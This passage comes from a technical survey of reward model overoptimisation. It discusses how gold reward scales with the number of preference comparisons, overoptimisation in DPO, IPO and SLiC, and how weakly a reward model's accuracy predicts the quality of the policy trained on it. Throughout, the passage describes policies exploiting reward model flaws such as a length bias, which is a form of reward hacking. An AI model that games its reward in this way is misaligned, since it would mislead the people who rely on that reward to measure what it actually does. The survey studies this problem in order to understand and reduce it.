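|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 | 0.392 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, tilt | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 | 1.000 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 | 0.002 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the data better than √M or M. For the smallest proxy, the data are insufficient to tell √log M from log M. This is unsurprising, since the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise over this range when they share endpoints. With exact labels, √log M fits significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies under both methods.

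The match with the theory is looser than these figures suggest. Aouad and colleagues tested the proxies on 128 prompts absent from training, with new responses. Taken literally, the theorem rules out any gain on these prompts, because it assumes that comparisons provide no information about other responses. They treat p as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

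Growth like √log M can't be compared directly with the 1/√m rate of the classical bounds, because the first describes a reward that grows without limit and the second describes an error that shrinks towards a limit. To compare them, suppose the best achievable gold score falls short of a ceiling by an amount proportional to 1/√M. Then 72% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would have happened by 6,000, compared with 41% under √log M.

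Aouad and colleagues did not fit a curve with a ceiling. But if ten points lie exactly on their √log M curve, evenly spaced on that scale as in their experiment, the best curve of the form a − b/√M explains only 89% of the variance. Replacing 1/√M with M^(−1/10) raises this to more than 99%, and M^(−1/10) is the rate at which the entropy integral converges for a very rich class with an entropy exponent of 10. The slow growth is therefore hard to reconcile with the classical 1/√M rate, but it does not distinguish the selection argument from uniform convergence over such a class.

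### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO overoptimises even though it trains no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic loss with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven values of the KL coefficient β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

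Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, though IPO was less prone to this. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. When β allowed a large divergence, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Repeated training on the same comparisons cannot have caused these declines, because no comparison had yet been repeated.

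Larger models again overoptimised less, contrary to what parameter counting would suggest. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest did so less, and hardly at all with IPO. In DPO one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so this experiment alone cannot show which role benefits from size. Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's size mattered and the policy's did not, which suggests that the benefit comes from a larger reward model.

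Rafailov and colleagues also used the length of each response to predict its implicit reward, and length explained more of the variation for smaller models. They suggest that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features. This looks more like misspecification than overfitting, and resembles the straight line fitted to a curved reward for length. Win rates still rose and then fell when they corrected for length.

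They attribute the decline to the problem in Liu and colleagues' three-response example, where many policies achieve the same loss, including some that favour responses outside the data. In a toy task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Whether held-out accuracy predicts the policy

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but it disappeared among models of the same size. This is not what we would expect if the sampling gap were the main problem, because a reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons should then indicate how good a policy it will produce.

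In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten separate reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter network, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured a policy by its gain in gold score, as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold model directly. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which understates the 0.75 correlation, but proxies with similar accuracy did sometimes lead to very different policies.

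Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably help. It lowered the correlation for best-of-n to 0.64 and raised it for reinforcement learning only to 0.65. The quality of the test responses mattered more. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when the preferred response in each test pair ranked near the top in quality, and it best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when that response ranked in the middle. This fits a coverage explanation, because reinforcement learning pushed the policy further towards high-quality responses than best-of-n did, and a reward model has to be accurate on the responses the policy ends up producing.

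Accuracy can also fail to predict how well the policy performs for a reason unrelated to generalisation. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that reinforcement learning is slow if the responses the policy is likely to produce all have nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. The gradient is then tiny, and as the variance of the scores falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

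The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model in place of the true reward. Five proxy reward models differed in how many of their training prompts had pairs of responses from the initial policy instead of the dataset's original responses, which came from other sources. The table shows three of the five.

| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the original responses |
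|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the original responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of response was 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because Razin and colleagues included a perfectly accurate reward model that they had deliberately given a low variance. It also describes early training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall, especially under proxies that were accurate only on the original responses.

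Other studies disagree about accuracy:

- *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did.
- In an experiment that LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes, nine reward models each chose among 16 responses to 8,000 prompts. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of choices with DPO and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), accuracy predicted those votes better than any other measure. A reward model's performance in its weaker domains predicted them better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits any weak domain.
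- Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark and the results of best-of-16 sampling.
- For reward models that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy predicted policy quality poorly, while a score that also checks the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with it on one benchmark.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how far each policy moved. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, so accuracy near the reference policy should matter most. When Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models for reinforcement learning, models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different checkpoints (Llama Instruct and Tulu, for example), or when the reward model had learned from different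 prompts, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline.

### Pairwise accuracy can fall when errors do not grow

In the last row of the table from Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on the original responses is right on 76.2% of pairs of those responses but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy, a loss of 17.5 points before any optimisation. Much of this loss may come from the policy's pairs being harder to rank rather than from the transfer gap, since two responses from one policy tend to be closer in quality than two from different models. Even a reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses is right on only 66.0% of the policy's pairs.

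The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ_r, and the reward model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. Wen and colleagues express pairwise accuracy in this model as an integral and evaluate it numerically, but it has a closed form. The correlation between the difference in score and the difference in true reward is σ_r/√(σ_r² + σ²), and two normal variables with mean zero and correlation c have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(c)/π. Hence

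accuracy = ½ + arctan(σ_r/σ)/π.

Accuracy is 85% if the spread of quality is twice the spread of the errors, and 65% if it is half. The error on each response has the same distribution in both cases, so the mean squared error is the same and the transfer gap in squared error is zero.

Optimisation tends to narrow the spread of scores by concentrating the policy on high-scoring responses. In the earlier example with independent normal errors and σ_r = σ, accuracy is 75% on pairs from the reference policy and about 61% on pairs from best-of-1,000 sampling. Yet the true reward in that example never declines as n grows. A fall in accuracy on the policy's outputs is therefore weak evidence of overoptimisation unless the test pairs differ in quality by similar amounts before and after optimisation.

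A narrower spread of quality can lower accuracy towards 50%, but independent errors cannot push it below that. When the straight line fitted to a curved reward ranked only 0.2% of the policy's pairs correctly, its errors had reversed the order of the responses. *HARVE* also reports accuracy below 50% for real reward models. When responses were altered by what it calls "hedge stripping", a 3-billion-parameter model scored the original higher only 21% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter model did so 40% of the time. The benchmark counts ties as failures, but unless ties were very common, these models had learned to score the altered responses higher.
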